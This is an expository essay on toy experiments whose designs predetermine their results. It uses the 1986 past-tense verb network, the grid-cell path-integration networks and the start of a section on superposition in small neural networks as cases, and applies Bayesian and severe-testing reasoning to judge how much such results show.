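# Toy experiments that build in the conclusion they are meant to test

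## What it means for an experiment to build in its result

In a toy experiment, a researcher studies a question about a large or complicated system by building a small one from scratch. Economists and biologists have long done this, and researchers now also do it to study how AI systems learn or might go wrong. A small system is easy to run and inspect, and the researcher chooses everything in it, including the data, the design, the training goal and the scoring method. Those choices can also determine the result before anyone runs the experiment, in which case researchers learn little from it about the large system. One of the best-documented cases is forty years old and concerns how children learn English verbs.

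### The past-tense network

Young children learning English tend to say *came* and *went* correctly at first. Later they begin to say *comed* and *goed* as well, and only gradually return to using just the correct forms. Their accuracy on irregular verbs falls and then rises with age, a pattern psychologists call a U-shaped curve. The usual explanation for the dip was that children work out the rule of adding *-ed* and apply it too widely.

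In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland described a neural network that went through the same sequence without containing any such rule. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths, called weights, store what the network has learned. This one had 460 input units and 460 output units, with every input connected to every output. Each unit stood for a fact about three neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel with a stop before it and a nasal after it.

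To test a verb, the researchers switched on the input units that matched its stem. Each output unit added up the weights on its connections from the active inputs, and a higher sum made the unit more likely to come on. In training, they compared the output with the correct past tense, unit by unit. They raised a unit's weights from all the active inputs by one step if it had wrongly stayed off, and lowered them by one step if it had wrongly come on.

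The order of training mattered most. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. After the first ten rounds, the network did well on its ten verbs. From about round 11 to round 30, the regularised forms of the common irregular verbs (*gived* and the like) had a higher combined score than the correct forms. After that, the correct forms scored higher, and by round 200 the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

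A miniature version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows why. Each input pattern has one active unit from the group 1, 2, 3, one from 4, 5, 6, and one from 7, 8, which makes 18 patterns. The regular response keeps the first two units and replaces 7 with 8 or 8 with 7. One pattern, 1-4-7, breaks the rule and maps to itself. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on this exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, by which point each output unit was right nearly 90 per cent of the time. Then they introduced all 18 patterns. After ten passes, the network was replacing the 7 in the exception too, because 17 of the 18 patterns pushed the shared weights that way. After 40 passes it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, and after 500 it was nearly always right. They remarked that they had stacked the deck "very strongly against the exception" in this example.

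They also acknowledged that the training environment for the full-sized version was "designed to capture the essential characteristics necessary to produce the three stages", and that it exaggerated both the difference between early and late learning and the abruptness of the change. They argued in defence that a child probably learns past tenses only for verbs whose present tense the child already knows, and that vocabulary grows explosively at some point in childhood. The change in a real child's stock of verbs might therefore also look abrupt on a scale of years.

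### The jump in the verb list

Two years later Pinker and Prince examined the model in detail in *On Language and Connectionism*. They pointed out that the dip starts exactly when the 410 new verbs arrive, which raises the share of regular verbs from 20 to 80 per cent. Nothing inside the network causes the change. If the schedule were reversed, so that irregular verbs suddenly far outnumbered regular ones, the network could just as easily regularise first and master the exceptions later. They argued that the right shifts in the mixture would produce almost any shape of curve.

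To test whether children's verbs go through a similar shift, Pinker and Prince counted the verbs in records of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, at five stages of development, and of a fourth child at the one-word stage. The share of regular verbs stayed close to 50 per cent throughout, with no consistent rise before the errors began. It was 43 per cent in the speech of Eve's parents. The errors also did not always follow a burst of new vocabulary.

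Plural nouns also support this point. Only 4 of the 25 most frequent concrete nouns in a standard count have irregular plurals, so no child goes through a period when irregular plurals dominate. Yet Adam said *feet* nine times in the recordings before he first said *foots*.

The schedule also reversed the real frequencies of regular and irregular verbs. Irregular verbs are few but very common, and counting every occurrence, they outnumbered regular ones three to one in the speech Eve heard. The simulation presented *go* and *went* only ten times before it presented hundreds of regular verbs 190 times each. Pinker and Prince wondered whether 190 rounds on the first ten verbs would have fixed the irregular forms so firmly that no dip would follow. That experiment would have been easy to run, and it would have shown whether the dip depended on the number of early rounds.

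Pinker and Prince disputed what the curve could show. In *Pinker & Prince Reply (long version)* (1988), a letter that a colleague posted online for them, they denied ever having claimed that such networks cannot learn the past-tense rule in principle.

Defenders of the approach then tried to do without the jump. Plunkett, in *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition* (1991), trained networks on an artificial language of 500 short words, all present from the start. He varied how many words followed each type of past tense and how often each word came up. Depending on these frequencies, many of the networks still overgeneralised, treating an arbitrary pair like *go* and *went* as regular and later recovering. When the sound of a word gave no clue to its class, no network mastered all the classes at once.

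In *From rote learning to system building* (1993), Plunkett and Marchman enlarged the verb list gradually and reported that the shift from rote learning to systematic treatment depended on how many regular and irregular verbs the list contained. In *The acquisition of the English past tense in children and multilayered connectionist networks* (1995), Marcus replied that U-shaped development in their simulation also appeared only after an abrupt change in the training regime. He added that the newer network matched children less well than the 1986 one in some respects. It treated regular verbs as irregular more often than it regularised irregular ones, whereas children do the reverse.

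Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, later trained a much stronger modern network on the past tense with a fixed set of verbs. It learned the task almost perfectly, but its accuracy showed only small oscillations and no clear overall U. This is what one would expect if the jump had caused the curve, but the comparison isn't clean because they changed the network as well as the schedule.

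Kirov and Cotterell note that Plunkett and Marchman had found oscillations of this sort in children, with individual verbs wavering at different times. The single large U-shaped curve of 1986 may therefore have been too simple a picture of how children learn.

The wider dispute over rules never ended in agreement. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it unclear who had won, although the model's core ideas had spread through the study of language. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to a defence of language models, describes forty years of failure by neural networks to reproduce children's patterns of learning. On the narrower question of the 1986 curve, Pinker and Prince had the better argument.

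### What to call it, and where it gets in

The past-tense network is a toy model: a small, fully specified system that researchers build to study one phenomenon they think occurs in larger systems. The larger system here is a child, and in the other cases it is mostly a large neural network. The U-shaped curve is a built-in result, an outcome that the design would have produced whether or not the hypothesis about the real system is true. Children might regularise because they suddenly learn many regular verbs, or because a separate rule-learning faculty matures at a certain age. With the same verb list, the simulation gives the same U in either case.

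The network was also an existence proof, meaning it showed that something can happen in at least one system but not how common it is. Before 1986, a reasonable person could believe that a system without an explicit rule would never produce *gived* after having produced *gave*. The network did, and the schedule alone was not enough to cause this. A plain lookup table given the same lessons in the same order would have stored *gave* in round one and returned it every time after that. The dip needed a system in which learning new verbs disturbs the weights that hold old ones.

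Built-in results can come from the data, the architecture, the loss or the evaluation, and the 1986 model has something to show for each.

Data can build in the result. The clearest example is the verb list and its timing, and another is the equal repetition of verbs within the list. Plunkett quotes the linguist Thomas Bever, who suspected that with realistic frequencies the model would have learned the irregular verbs and might never have had enough evidence about the regular ones.

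**Architecture** is the arrangement of units and connections, together with the form in which information enters and leaves. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted a code for sounds that would make the regularities of the past tense stand out. They also blurred the code by switching on related units with a probability of 0.9, because this gave fast generalisation while keeping the verbs distinct. The critics Lachter and Bever called such aids TRICS, for "The Representations that It Crucially Supposes".

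Most modern neural networks stack several layers of units with a simple nonlinear function between them, often a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers can do no more than a single layer. A ReLU lets the network respond to values on one side of a threshold and ignore those on the other. A researcher who puts a ReLU at a particular point has therefore already partly decided what the network can represent there.

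**Loss.** Training adjusts the weights, usually in many small steps, to reduce a number called the loss, which defines which errors count and how much. In Kirov and Cotterell's reconstruction in modern terms, the 1986 network's loss ignored any output on the correct side of zero, however far it was from its target. If the target is +1, an output of +3 gives a loss of zero, and an output of −3 gives a loss of 3.

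Mean squared error, also called L2 loss, averages the squares of the errors. It is 4 for the first answer and 16 for the second, so training to reduce it favors changing an answer that the 1986 procedure would have left alone. When either loss is summed over a list in which four verbs in five are regular, early training mostly pushes the network toward the regular pattern.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It works the same way as the earlier training, but the model starts with everything it learned before, and the researcher's choice of dataset may determine how the model then behaves.

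**Evaluation.** To draw the learning curve, Rumelhart and McClelland compared the strength of four candidate answers for each verb: the correct past, the unchanged stem, the stem with *-ed*, and the past with *-ed*. Letting the network assemble any string of sounds throughout training would have taken an estimated three years of computer time. When they did allow this, on 86 verbs that were not in the training set, most of the answers were sensible, but the network once gave *membled* as the past of *mail*. Scoring only four candidates excludes errors like *membled*, so it may have made the network's errors look more like a child's than they were.

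### How far a result should move belief

There is a simple way to state what a built-in result lacks. Take a hypothesis H and a result E. Ask how probable E is if H is true, and how probable it is if H is false. The ratio of the two is what the evidence is worth. In odds form, Bayes' rule reads:

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × (probability of E if H is true ÷ probability of E if H is false)

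Suppose someone initially gives hypothesis H a probability of 0.3, which is odds of 3 to 7. If the design guarantees result E, then E has probability 1 whether or not H is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and observing E leaves the probability of H at 0.3. If E would instead appear with probability 0.8 when H is true and 0.2 when it is false, the ratio is 4. Observing E then raises the odds to 12 to 7 and the probability to 12/19, or about 0.63.

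| Probability of E if H is true | Probability of E if H is false | Ratio | Belief in H, starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.63 |

The third row is probably the most common case in practice. The design makes the result likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, but seldom guarantees it. The result is then only weak evidence for the hypothesis, though it is often treated as strong evidence.

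The second experiment could also have lowered belief in H, from 0.3 to about 0.10, if E had not appeared. The average of the two possible resulting beliefs, weighted by how likely each outcome was beforehand (0.38 and 0.62), is exactly 0.3. This average equals the starting belief in any experiment, so an experiment that could raise belief in H could also lower it, and one with only one possible outcome cannot change it.

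With a toy model like this one, the evidence E is the match between the network and the child. The network's U-shaped curve can't be evidence by itself, because the network's behaviour does not depend on how children's minds work. We should expect a match if children learn as the network does. If they learn in some other way, a match would be a coincidence unless the experiment's design built it in, as the two-stage verb list did.

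Other matches in the same study were not arranged. Children tend to leave verbs that end in *t* or *d* unchanged in the past tense, as English does with *hit*, and so did the network. Pinker and Prince agreed that this played no part in the network's design and gave the model credit for it. But they also argued that a learner of rules would pick up the same pattern, which is easy to spot in English. If they are right, the ratio is again near 1, this time because the rival theory also predicts the match. Redesigning the simulation would not help. One would need a case in which the two theories predict different results, such as a language where the unchanged verbs share some other sound.

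The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo reaches a similar standard without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. In her account, a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. An experiment that builds in its result has no severity, because a false hypothesis would pass every time. The idea goes back to Karl Popper. Morcos and Leavitt quote him in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) on how little a confirmation means when nobody has tried to find a refutation.

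Mayo's version usefully draws attention to the whole procedure, including unreported attempts. Suppose a researcher tries ten independent variants of the experiment with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, then publishes one that works. The chance that at least one variant works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, if H is false, and practically 1 if H is true. The ratio therefore falls from 4 to about 1.12, and belief in H moves from 0.30 to 0.32. This freedom to choose among reasonable designs and analyses is called researcher degrees of freedom. One way to limit it is preregistration, which means publishing the plan in advance.

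Morcos and Leavitt give the example of saliency maps, which are convincing-looking pictures that highlight the parts of an image on which a network's decision supposedly depended, such as the ears of a cat. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that several of the methods produced nearly identical maps after the researchers reset all the network's weights to random values or trained it on shuffled labels. In many cases the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that uses no information about the network.

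So a sensible-looking map was about as likely whether or not the network had learned anything about cats. A control condition showed this. It was a version of the experiment with the supposed cause removed, in which the effect should disappear. The equivalent for the past-tense network is the same network trained on all 420 verbs from the first round.

### Three hypotheses behind one result

A result can be decisive for one hypothesis and worthless for another, and a lot of disagreement over toy experiments comes from not stating which hypothesis is meant. There are usually at least three hypotheses to distinguish.

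The weakest claim is that something can happen at all. One instance is enough to show this, because the probability of seeing it would be zero if it were impossible. The likelihood ratio therefore has no upper limit. Searching for favourable settings doesn't weaken the evidence, because the claim is only that such settings exist.

Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, call results of this kind how-possibly explanations, as distinct from how-actually explanations, which identify the actual mechanism. One of their examples is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of token on a grid and moved them according to a mild preference, for example that a third of a token's neighbours be of its own kind. Segregated blocks still formed. The model could not explain the segregation of any actual city, but it undermined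 the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice. Suzuki and Sugawara follow the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff in holding that learning from a model is a justified change in confidence of this kind.

The situation imagined in an existence proof has to be credible to people who know the field. If a modeller writes the outcome directly into the rules, it will certainly occur, but nobody doubted that it could occur under those rules. An existence proof is worth something when its assumptions don't seem, before the experiment is run, to build in the result.

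The next hypothesis is that training finds suitable weights, which is different from showing that they exist. Plunkett illustrates the difference with a five-unit network that computes "exclusive or", which means answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. He set its weights by hand. This proves that suitable weights exist, but a training procedure starting from random weights may settle on a poor solution that every small change makes worse. For networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, like the 1986 network, Rumelhart and McClelland note a mathematical result guaranteeing that their procedure finds working weights if any exist, although strictly this applies to units that respond without randomness. Networks with more than one such layer have no such guarantee. Anyone who claims that training finds something also has to specify the training procedure, the data, and how many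 of the runs succeeded.

The strongest hypothesis is that the effect occurs in the real system, whether that is children or large AI models as people build and use them. This is usually the hypothesis readers care about, but a toy result tends to have a ratio close to 1 for it. The past-tense network did well on the first hypothesis and, given its schedule, reasonably well on the second. Its explanation of why children's errors begin when they do depended on a claim about children's vocabularies. Pinker and Prince were able to check that claim without running a network, and they found that it did not hold.

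### Neighbouring faults

A built-in result is easily confused with one that merely fails to generalise. The outcome of Plunkett's simulations with a constant vocabulary was not fixed in advance. Overgeneralisation appeared at some frequencies and not at others, so each run was informative about networks of that kind. But his words were three sounds long and had no meanings, unlike children's words, so the finding may be sound for the network and still not apply to children. The remedy is to study a richer system. That would not fix a built-in result, which provides no evidence about the hypothesis in question, so a bigger network with the same jump in its verb list would have the same defect.

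Circular data analysis is a closer parallel. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues described it in 2009 as a widespread problem in neuroscience. Researchers would use a set of measurements to choose which part of the brain to study, then use the same measurements to show that the part responds strongly. If readings from 1,000 places are pure noise with an average of zero, the ten highest will still average about 2.7 standard deviations above zero. That effect comes entirely from the selection, so new readings from the same ten places would average close to zero.

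Fresh data can therefore correct that error, but not the problem with the past-tense curve. Rerunning the 1986 simulation with new random numbers, or with a different set of common verbs in the same proportions, would probably produce the U again, because the design causes it and every rerun copies the design. Because built-in results replicate so well, they are harder to catch than ordinary statistical flukes.

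Mikail Rubinov, a biomedical engineer at Vanderbilt University, has described a form of circularity that is even closer to building in the result. He calls it a "circular analysis of knowledge", according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Researchers test a new hypothesis about the brain without accounting for existing knowledge in the comparison, then present as a discovery something that known facts already imply. Their statistics may be sound. Rubinov estimates that in network neuroscience alone, the error may affect more than 3,000 studies from a single decade, over half of that field's papers.

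Such a study needs a comparison model that contains only the established facts, to see whether the "new" effect appears there too. In a toy experiment, those facts include the researcher's own design choices. Anyone who knew the order of the 1986 verb list and that the verbs shared their weights could have sketched the curve before the computer ran the model.

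## Grid cells from a training target that contains the pattern

In a more recent case, from neuroscience, the built-in conclusion was harder to spot than in the past-tense network. The decisive choice was which output researchers trained their networks to produce, and critics trained thousands of networks to show how much the results depended on it.

### Looking for the brain's map in a network

An animal can keep track of where it is, even in the dark, by adding up its movements from a known starting point. Neuroscientists call this path integration. The input is the animal's speed and direction at each moment, and the output is its position.

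Mammals have two kinds of neuron that seem to form a map of space. A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires when the animal is at one particular spot or at a few scattered ones. A grid cell, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the whole floor. Each spot's six nearest neighbours form a hexagon, so people call the pattern hexagonal. Grid cells come in a handful of groups, called modules. Within a module, the lattices share the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a sideways shift. From one module to the next, the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4.

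A popular explanation for this pattern is that it helps with path integration. Researchers tried to test the idea by training networks to path integrate and then looking for grid cells in them. If a network trained only on this task developed the same pattern as the brain, that would be good evidence that the task explains the pattern.

Two groups reported grid-like patterns in trained neural networks in 2018. Andrea Banino and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that the patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Cueva and Wei found them in simpler recurrent networks, which carry their activity over from one time step to the next. Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering grid cells, found it striking that a model "coming from a totally different perspective" had produced the pattern, according to The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells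 in the Brain*.

Cueva and Wei's grids were square in a square room, and Banino's were irregular. A year later, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, got clean hexagons by changing the training target and preventing the units' activity from falling below zero. Their longer account, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), also showed that Banino's units had no higher grid scores than smoothed random noise. Its first highlight was that networks "trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells".

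In their experiments, a simulated animal wanders around a square box 2.2 metres on a side. At each step the network receives the animal's velocity and has to report its position through 512 output units that stand for place cells. Each output unit has a preferred spot, and the researchers set the training target by specifying how active the unit should be at every distance from that spot. After training, they map where in the box each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) is active, and give the map a grid score, which is high if the map looks much the same after a turn of 60 degrees.

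### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how often a network that learns path integration also develops grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a hyperparameter sweep, which tries many combinations of the settings a researcher fixes before training. The sweep covered four kinds of recurrent network, four activation functions, three optimisers (procedures for adjusting the weights) and five kinds of target, as well as different losses and random seeds.

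Two choices in the search favoured the original claim. It couldn't cover every combination of settings, so it concentrated on those close to settings that had produced grids in earlier work. The standard for success was also lenient. A network counted as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit had a grid score above 0.8, and some units reached high scores with a triangular shape that didn't repeat across the floor.

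Most of the networks learned to locate the animal to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one grid-like unit. Networks trained to report x and y coordinates or polar coordinates (a distance and an angle) developed no grids. Neither did networks whose target for each place cell was a Gaussian, a bump of activity that fades with distance from the cell's preferred spot. Grids appeared only when the target was a narrow bump minus a wider one. With this centre-surround shape, a place cell is active at its preferred spot and suppressed in a ring around it.

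The sweep exposes a built-in result because it separates path integration from the choice of training target, which the original experiments had changed together. All the successful networks could path integrate, so if that were enough to produce grids, most of them should have had some, whatever the target. Instead, whether grids appeared depended on the target. The special target also didn't make the networks any better at path integration, so performance on the task was no reason to prefer it.

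Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the published formula differed from the code. The earlier papers described the target as a difference of two Gaussians of equal height:

target = exp(−d²/2s²) − exp(−d²/2w²)

Here d is the distance from the preferred spot, s is the width of the narrow bump and w the width of the wide one. The code instead used a difference of softmaxes. A softmax divides each value by the total across all the place cells, so that the values add up to 1. Networks trained on the published formula developed no grids.

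Schaeffer and colleagues then kept the Gaussians and varied their relative heights. The 2019 theory predicts grids only within a range of height ratios. No networks outside that range produced grids, but most networks inside it scored no better than smoothed noise. In a dense search of the range, one of 1,086 runs did at least as well as the softmax version, at a height ratio of about 3.57. Two other runs with the same settings but different random seeds did poorly. The methods section of Sorscher and colleagues' 2023 article does give the softmax formula.

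In another test they started from the settings that worked best and made the simulated place cells more like real ones, which vary in width and often have several preferred spots. The networks located the animal as accurately as before, but the grids disappeared.

### Why subtracting two bumps gives hexagons

Sorscher and colleagues had already worked out most of the explanation in 2019. They simplified the problem to a single hidden unit whose activity across the floor is a pattern g of fixed overall strength, and they measured errors by their squares. The output layer can only scale this pattern up or down for each place cell. The error that remains is then

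error = constant − gᵀΣg

where Σ is a table with one entry for each pair of locations. The entry is large if the target calls for similar place-cell activity at the two locations. Training therefore favours the pattern g that makes gᵀΣg as large as possible.

If the preferred spots cover the floor evenly, the similarity between two locations depends only on the distance and direction between them. By a standard result, the best patterns are then plane waves, which are parallel stripes of high and low activity. The value of each wave is its power in the target bump, which measures how strongly the bump contains stripes of that spacing. Fourier analysis computes this power for each spacing.

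A single Gaussian has the most power at the longest wavelengths, so on a large floor it favours a unit with the same activity everywhere. Subtracting a wider Gaussian removes long waves, and the narrow Gaussian has little power at short wavelengths, so the power of the difference peaks at an intermediate wavelength. The table shows this for widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, which were among the best settings in the sweep. The values are for an infinite floor and are scaled so that the narrow Gaussian alone has power 1 for uniform activity.

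| Wave repeats every | Narrow bump alone | Narrow minus wide, equal totals | Narrow minus wide, equal heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (uniform activity) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| 220 cm | 0.89 | 0.02 | 4.93 |
| 110 cm | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 78 cm | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 40 cm | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The softmax version corresponds roughly to the column with equal totals, because each of its two bumps adds up to 1. The bumps cancel exactly for uniform activity, and the peak is at about 78 centimetres. With equal heights, as in the published formula, the wide bump covers four times the area of the narrow one, so it outweighs the narrow bump at long wavelengths and the peak is again at uniform activity. The bumps would cancel if the narrow one were four times as high as the wide one, which is close to the ratio of 3.57 in the one successful run.

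Stripes with the best spacing can run in any direction, and every mixture of them fits the target equally well. Networks whose units could have negative activity learned irregular mixtures. Forbidding negative activity favors mixtures that dip less below zero. If three sets of stripes, each varying between −1 and 1, lie at 60 degrees to one another and their crests meet at the same points, their sum ranges from −1.5 to 3. The sum of two such sets at right angles ranges from −2 to 2. For the same overall strength, the three-way mixture dips least below zero, and its peaks form a hexagonal lattice.

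In the mathematical version, the penalty on negative activity adds a cubic term to the objective. This term rewards groups of three waves whose frequency vectors (arrows giving each wave's direction and frequency) add up to zero. If the three vectors have the same length, they form an equilateral triangle.

The calculation also explains the grid spacing. With the widths in the table, the peaks of the lattice would be about 91 centimetres apart, and doubling both widths would double that distance. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the spacing in trained networks grew steadily with the width of the target, and that almost every network had only one spacing, whereas an animal has several. When they varied the width in small steps to imitate a series of modules, the ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to 1.4. The spacing depends on a width that the researcher chose, so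 it can't serve as a prediction about animals.

None of these steps involves movement. The 2019 experiments included a control of the kind described earlier. A single-layer network received simulated place-cell activity directly, with no velocity signal, which removed the supposed cause, path integration. The network still learned hexagonal grids when the place cells had a centre-surround shape and it could not use negative values.

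Designers of older grid-cell models built the centre-surround shape into the connections by hand. Each unit excited its near neighbours and inhibited those further away, which produces hexagonal activity. Sorscher and colleagues objected that such models cannot show why hexagons are useful, since hand-tuning the connections assumes hexagons from the start. They were right, but the objection also applies to a trained network with a centre-surround target. By their own analysis, learning in the trained network follows the same kind of equation as activity in the hand-wired one, with the similarity table Σ in place of the connections.

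### The reply and the rejoinders

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied that the new results agreed with their theory. They wrote that hexagonal grids appear "precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and do not appear when it predicts they should not.

They had a fair point about disclosure. The 2019 paper had stated that the patterns depend "sensitively" on the shape of the place cells' responses. The brief summary of the 2023 article also calls centre-surround outputs essential, although its highlights and abstract don't mention them. But the reply greatly weakens the original claim, because if a theory about the target correctly predicts when grids appear, then the target explains them.

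The critics made much the same argument in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues. They objected that researchers had chosen an unlikely target that produces grids and then presented the grids as a natural result of path integration. They said they were not objecting to fine-tuning itself, since all such networks need some.

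They also addressed two factual disputes, one of them over how sensitive the grids are to the width of the target. They said the reply had shown robust grids only for widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, and in networks with 4,096 hidden units rather than the 1,024 they had used. When they repeated their sweep from 8 to 20 centimetres with the larger networks, modest changes in width still made the grids disappear.

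The other dispute was over plain Gaussian targets, which would be easier to justify biologically. Sorscher and colleagues had released code in which these targets produced lattices, though square ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a more complicated network with 50 per cent dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in one layer at each training step. When they reduced the dropout or changed the optimiser, the lattices disappeared, but the network still path-integrated as well as before.

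The theory was also less exact than the reply suggested. It predicts that preventing negative activity should favour hexagonal over square patterns, but in the critics' runs this raised the scores for both, and the square scores more. Together with the single success in 1,086 runs, this result suggests that the right frequencies in the target are necessary for grids but don't guarantee them.

A centre-surround target might still be justified if real place cells behaved that way. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, checked this against 320 recording sessions from animals. The theory assumes that the similarity between two locations depends only on their relative position. This was not true in the recordings, and the dominant patterns in the data were not periodic. The p-values were tiny, but the tests compared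 the recordings with idealised simulated cells, from which real data would almost certainly differ to some extent. The lack of periodic patterns is more informative, because the theory's explanation of the grids depends on such patterns.

The critics found no sign of a suppressed ring around the preferred spot in published measurements of the voltage inside individual place cells. Sorscher and colleagues had also suggested that the target might represent the combined input from grid cells to a place cell, but the critics knew of no technique that could measure that input.

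Defenders also argued that the trained networks predict recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from another mouse do. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that this had little to do with grids. The predictions came from linear regression, and networks with more varied activity did better because they give the regression more to work with, whatever the data. Sorscher and colleagues reported that in rats, random patterns matching only the averages and correlations of the real recordings predicted them about as well as another animal's neurons did. A good prediction is therefore likely whether or not the network works like the brain.

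### What path integration does explain

In *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, a review of twenty years of theories about grid cells, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) argue that the need for finely tuned parameters is "clearly not fatal", because the brain could simply use those parameters. This seems right, since evolution had a long time to tune the system, and animals might have a solution that is rare among randomly configured networks. The share of successful runs in a sweep depends on which settings the researchers included, so it doesn't measure how likely the brain was to develop grid cells.

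They see the choice of target as a more serious threat. The hexagons depend on centre-surround curves, which fit real place cells worse than plain Gaussians do. One could treat this link as a prediction about the brain, but there is currently no evidence for it.

Dorrell and Whittington still find a role for path integration. A target with the right frequencies can produce hexagonal units without it, but the units' lattices fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other, unlike those in real modules. When the network also has to path integrate, the lattices line up, even with the disputed target.

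There is a good reason for the difference. If all the cells in a module have the same lattice and differ only by a shift, a step north always passes activity from one cell to the same other cell, wherever the animal is. Cells with unrelated patterns would need a separate rule for each combination of active cells. But shared lattices are wasteful for simply marking position, because two places that produce the same response in one cell produce the same response in the whole module.

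Dorrell and Whittington searched directly for the best codes for position, without a centre-surround target, to see which requirements matter. They limited the number of neurons and ruled out negative activity. They then varied whether the code had to support path integration and how they measured its quality. A linear measure keeps rewarding a code for separating places that are already easy to tell apart, while a nonlinear measure only rewards it for separating places that are still easy to confuse.

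| Measure of quality | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several spots each | Several grid modules |

This is a much better test of the original idea, because grids appear when the code has to support path integration and disappear when it doesn't. But with plenty of neurons, place cells come out best in all four cases. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that arrive at several aligned modules as the best solution, one from their own group and one from Schaeffer and colleagues, and both use the same nonlinear measure. Both groups knew what pattern they hoped to find, but neither model's target contains the grid's spacing.

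Evidence from animals supports the same conclusion. Removing a type of glutamate receptor in and around the entorhinal cortex of mice disrupted their grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration.

It's less clear that trained networks use their grid units as animals do. Sorscher and colleagues found that removing the most grid-like units badly damaged path integration in their network. But Dorrell and Whittington cite two later studies in which units with striped activity contributed most to path integration, and one of those networks could path integrate without its grid units. No trained network of the standard kind has reproduced the cells that seem to update the brain's estimate of position, which respond to both a grid location and a direction of travel.

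The 2018 claim that a generic network will develop grid cells if it learns to path integrate is therefore wrong, because thousands of networks learned the task without them. The 2019 networks still show that a trained network can path integrate and have hexagonal units, but they are poor evidence about why brains have such cells. The broader idea that grid cells serve path integration has held up, mostly because of animal experiments and models that don't depend on the disputed target. In the disputed networks, path integration explains why the lattices align, while the hexagons and their spacing come from the target and the ban on negative activity.

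## Superposition from sparse data, a ReLU and a reconstruction loss

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to show how a layer could represent more features than it has dimensions, which they called superposition. The grid-cell networks depended on a setting that few readers noticed, but this paper states nearly all its assumptions, and a reader can predict the main result with a few lines of algebra. The result helped change how researchers study large language models, so it matters whether superposition also occurs in those models.

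### Why neurons seemed hard to read

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. The simplest method is to look at the inputs that most activate a single hidden unit, or neuron. Sometimes this works well. For example, many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, respond to curves. Other neurons, called polysemantic neurons, respond to things with no obvious connection. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

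A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "this text is in French". Suppose each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with 100 neurons has only 100 perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition means storing more features than the layer has dimensions. This causes interference, because each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of the others. Interference matters less if the features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

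If large networks work this way, single neurons are the wrong units to study, and researchers first have to recover the hidden directions. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Elhage and colleagues set out to demonstrate superposition unambiguously in a neural network, which no one had done before as far as they knew.

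### The model and its assumptions

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The network compresses the list into m hidden values, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights in which each column gives one feature's direction in the hidden layer. A column of zeros means that the network doesn't represent that feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and multiplying h by it measures how far h points in each feature's direction. The bias b adds a constant to each output. The loss is squared error, with each feature's squared error multiplied by an importance that the researchers set.

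| Choice | Reason that Elhage and colleagues gave |
|---|---|
| Features are sparse | Stated as an assumption about real data |
| There are more features than dimensions | Stated as an assumption about real data |
| Features differ in importance | Stated as an assumption about real data |
| Features are independent | A starting point, which they relaxed in later experiments |
| Active values are uniform between 0 and 1 | An arbitrary choice, as they acknowledged |
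| The same weights write and read each feature | It leaves no doubt about a feature's direction, and it works |
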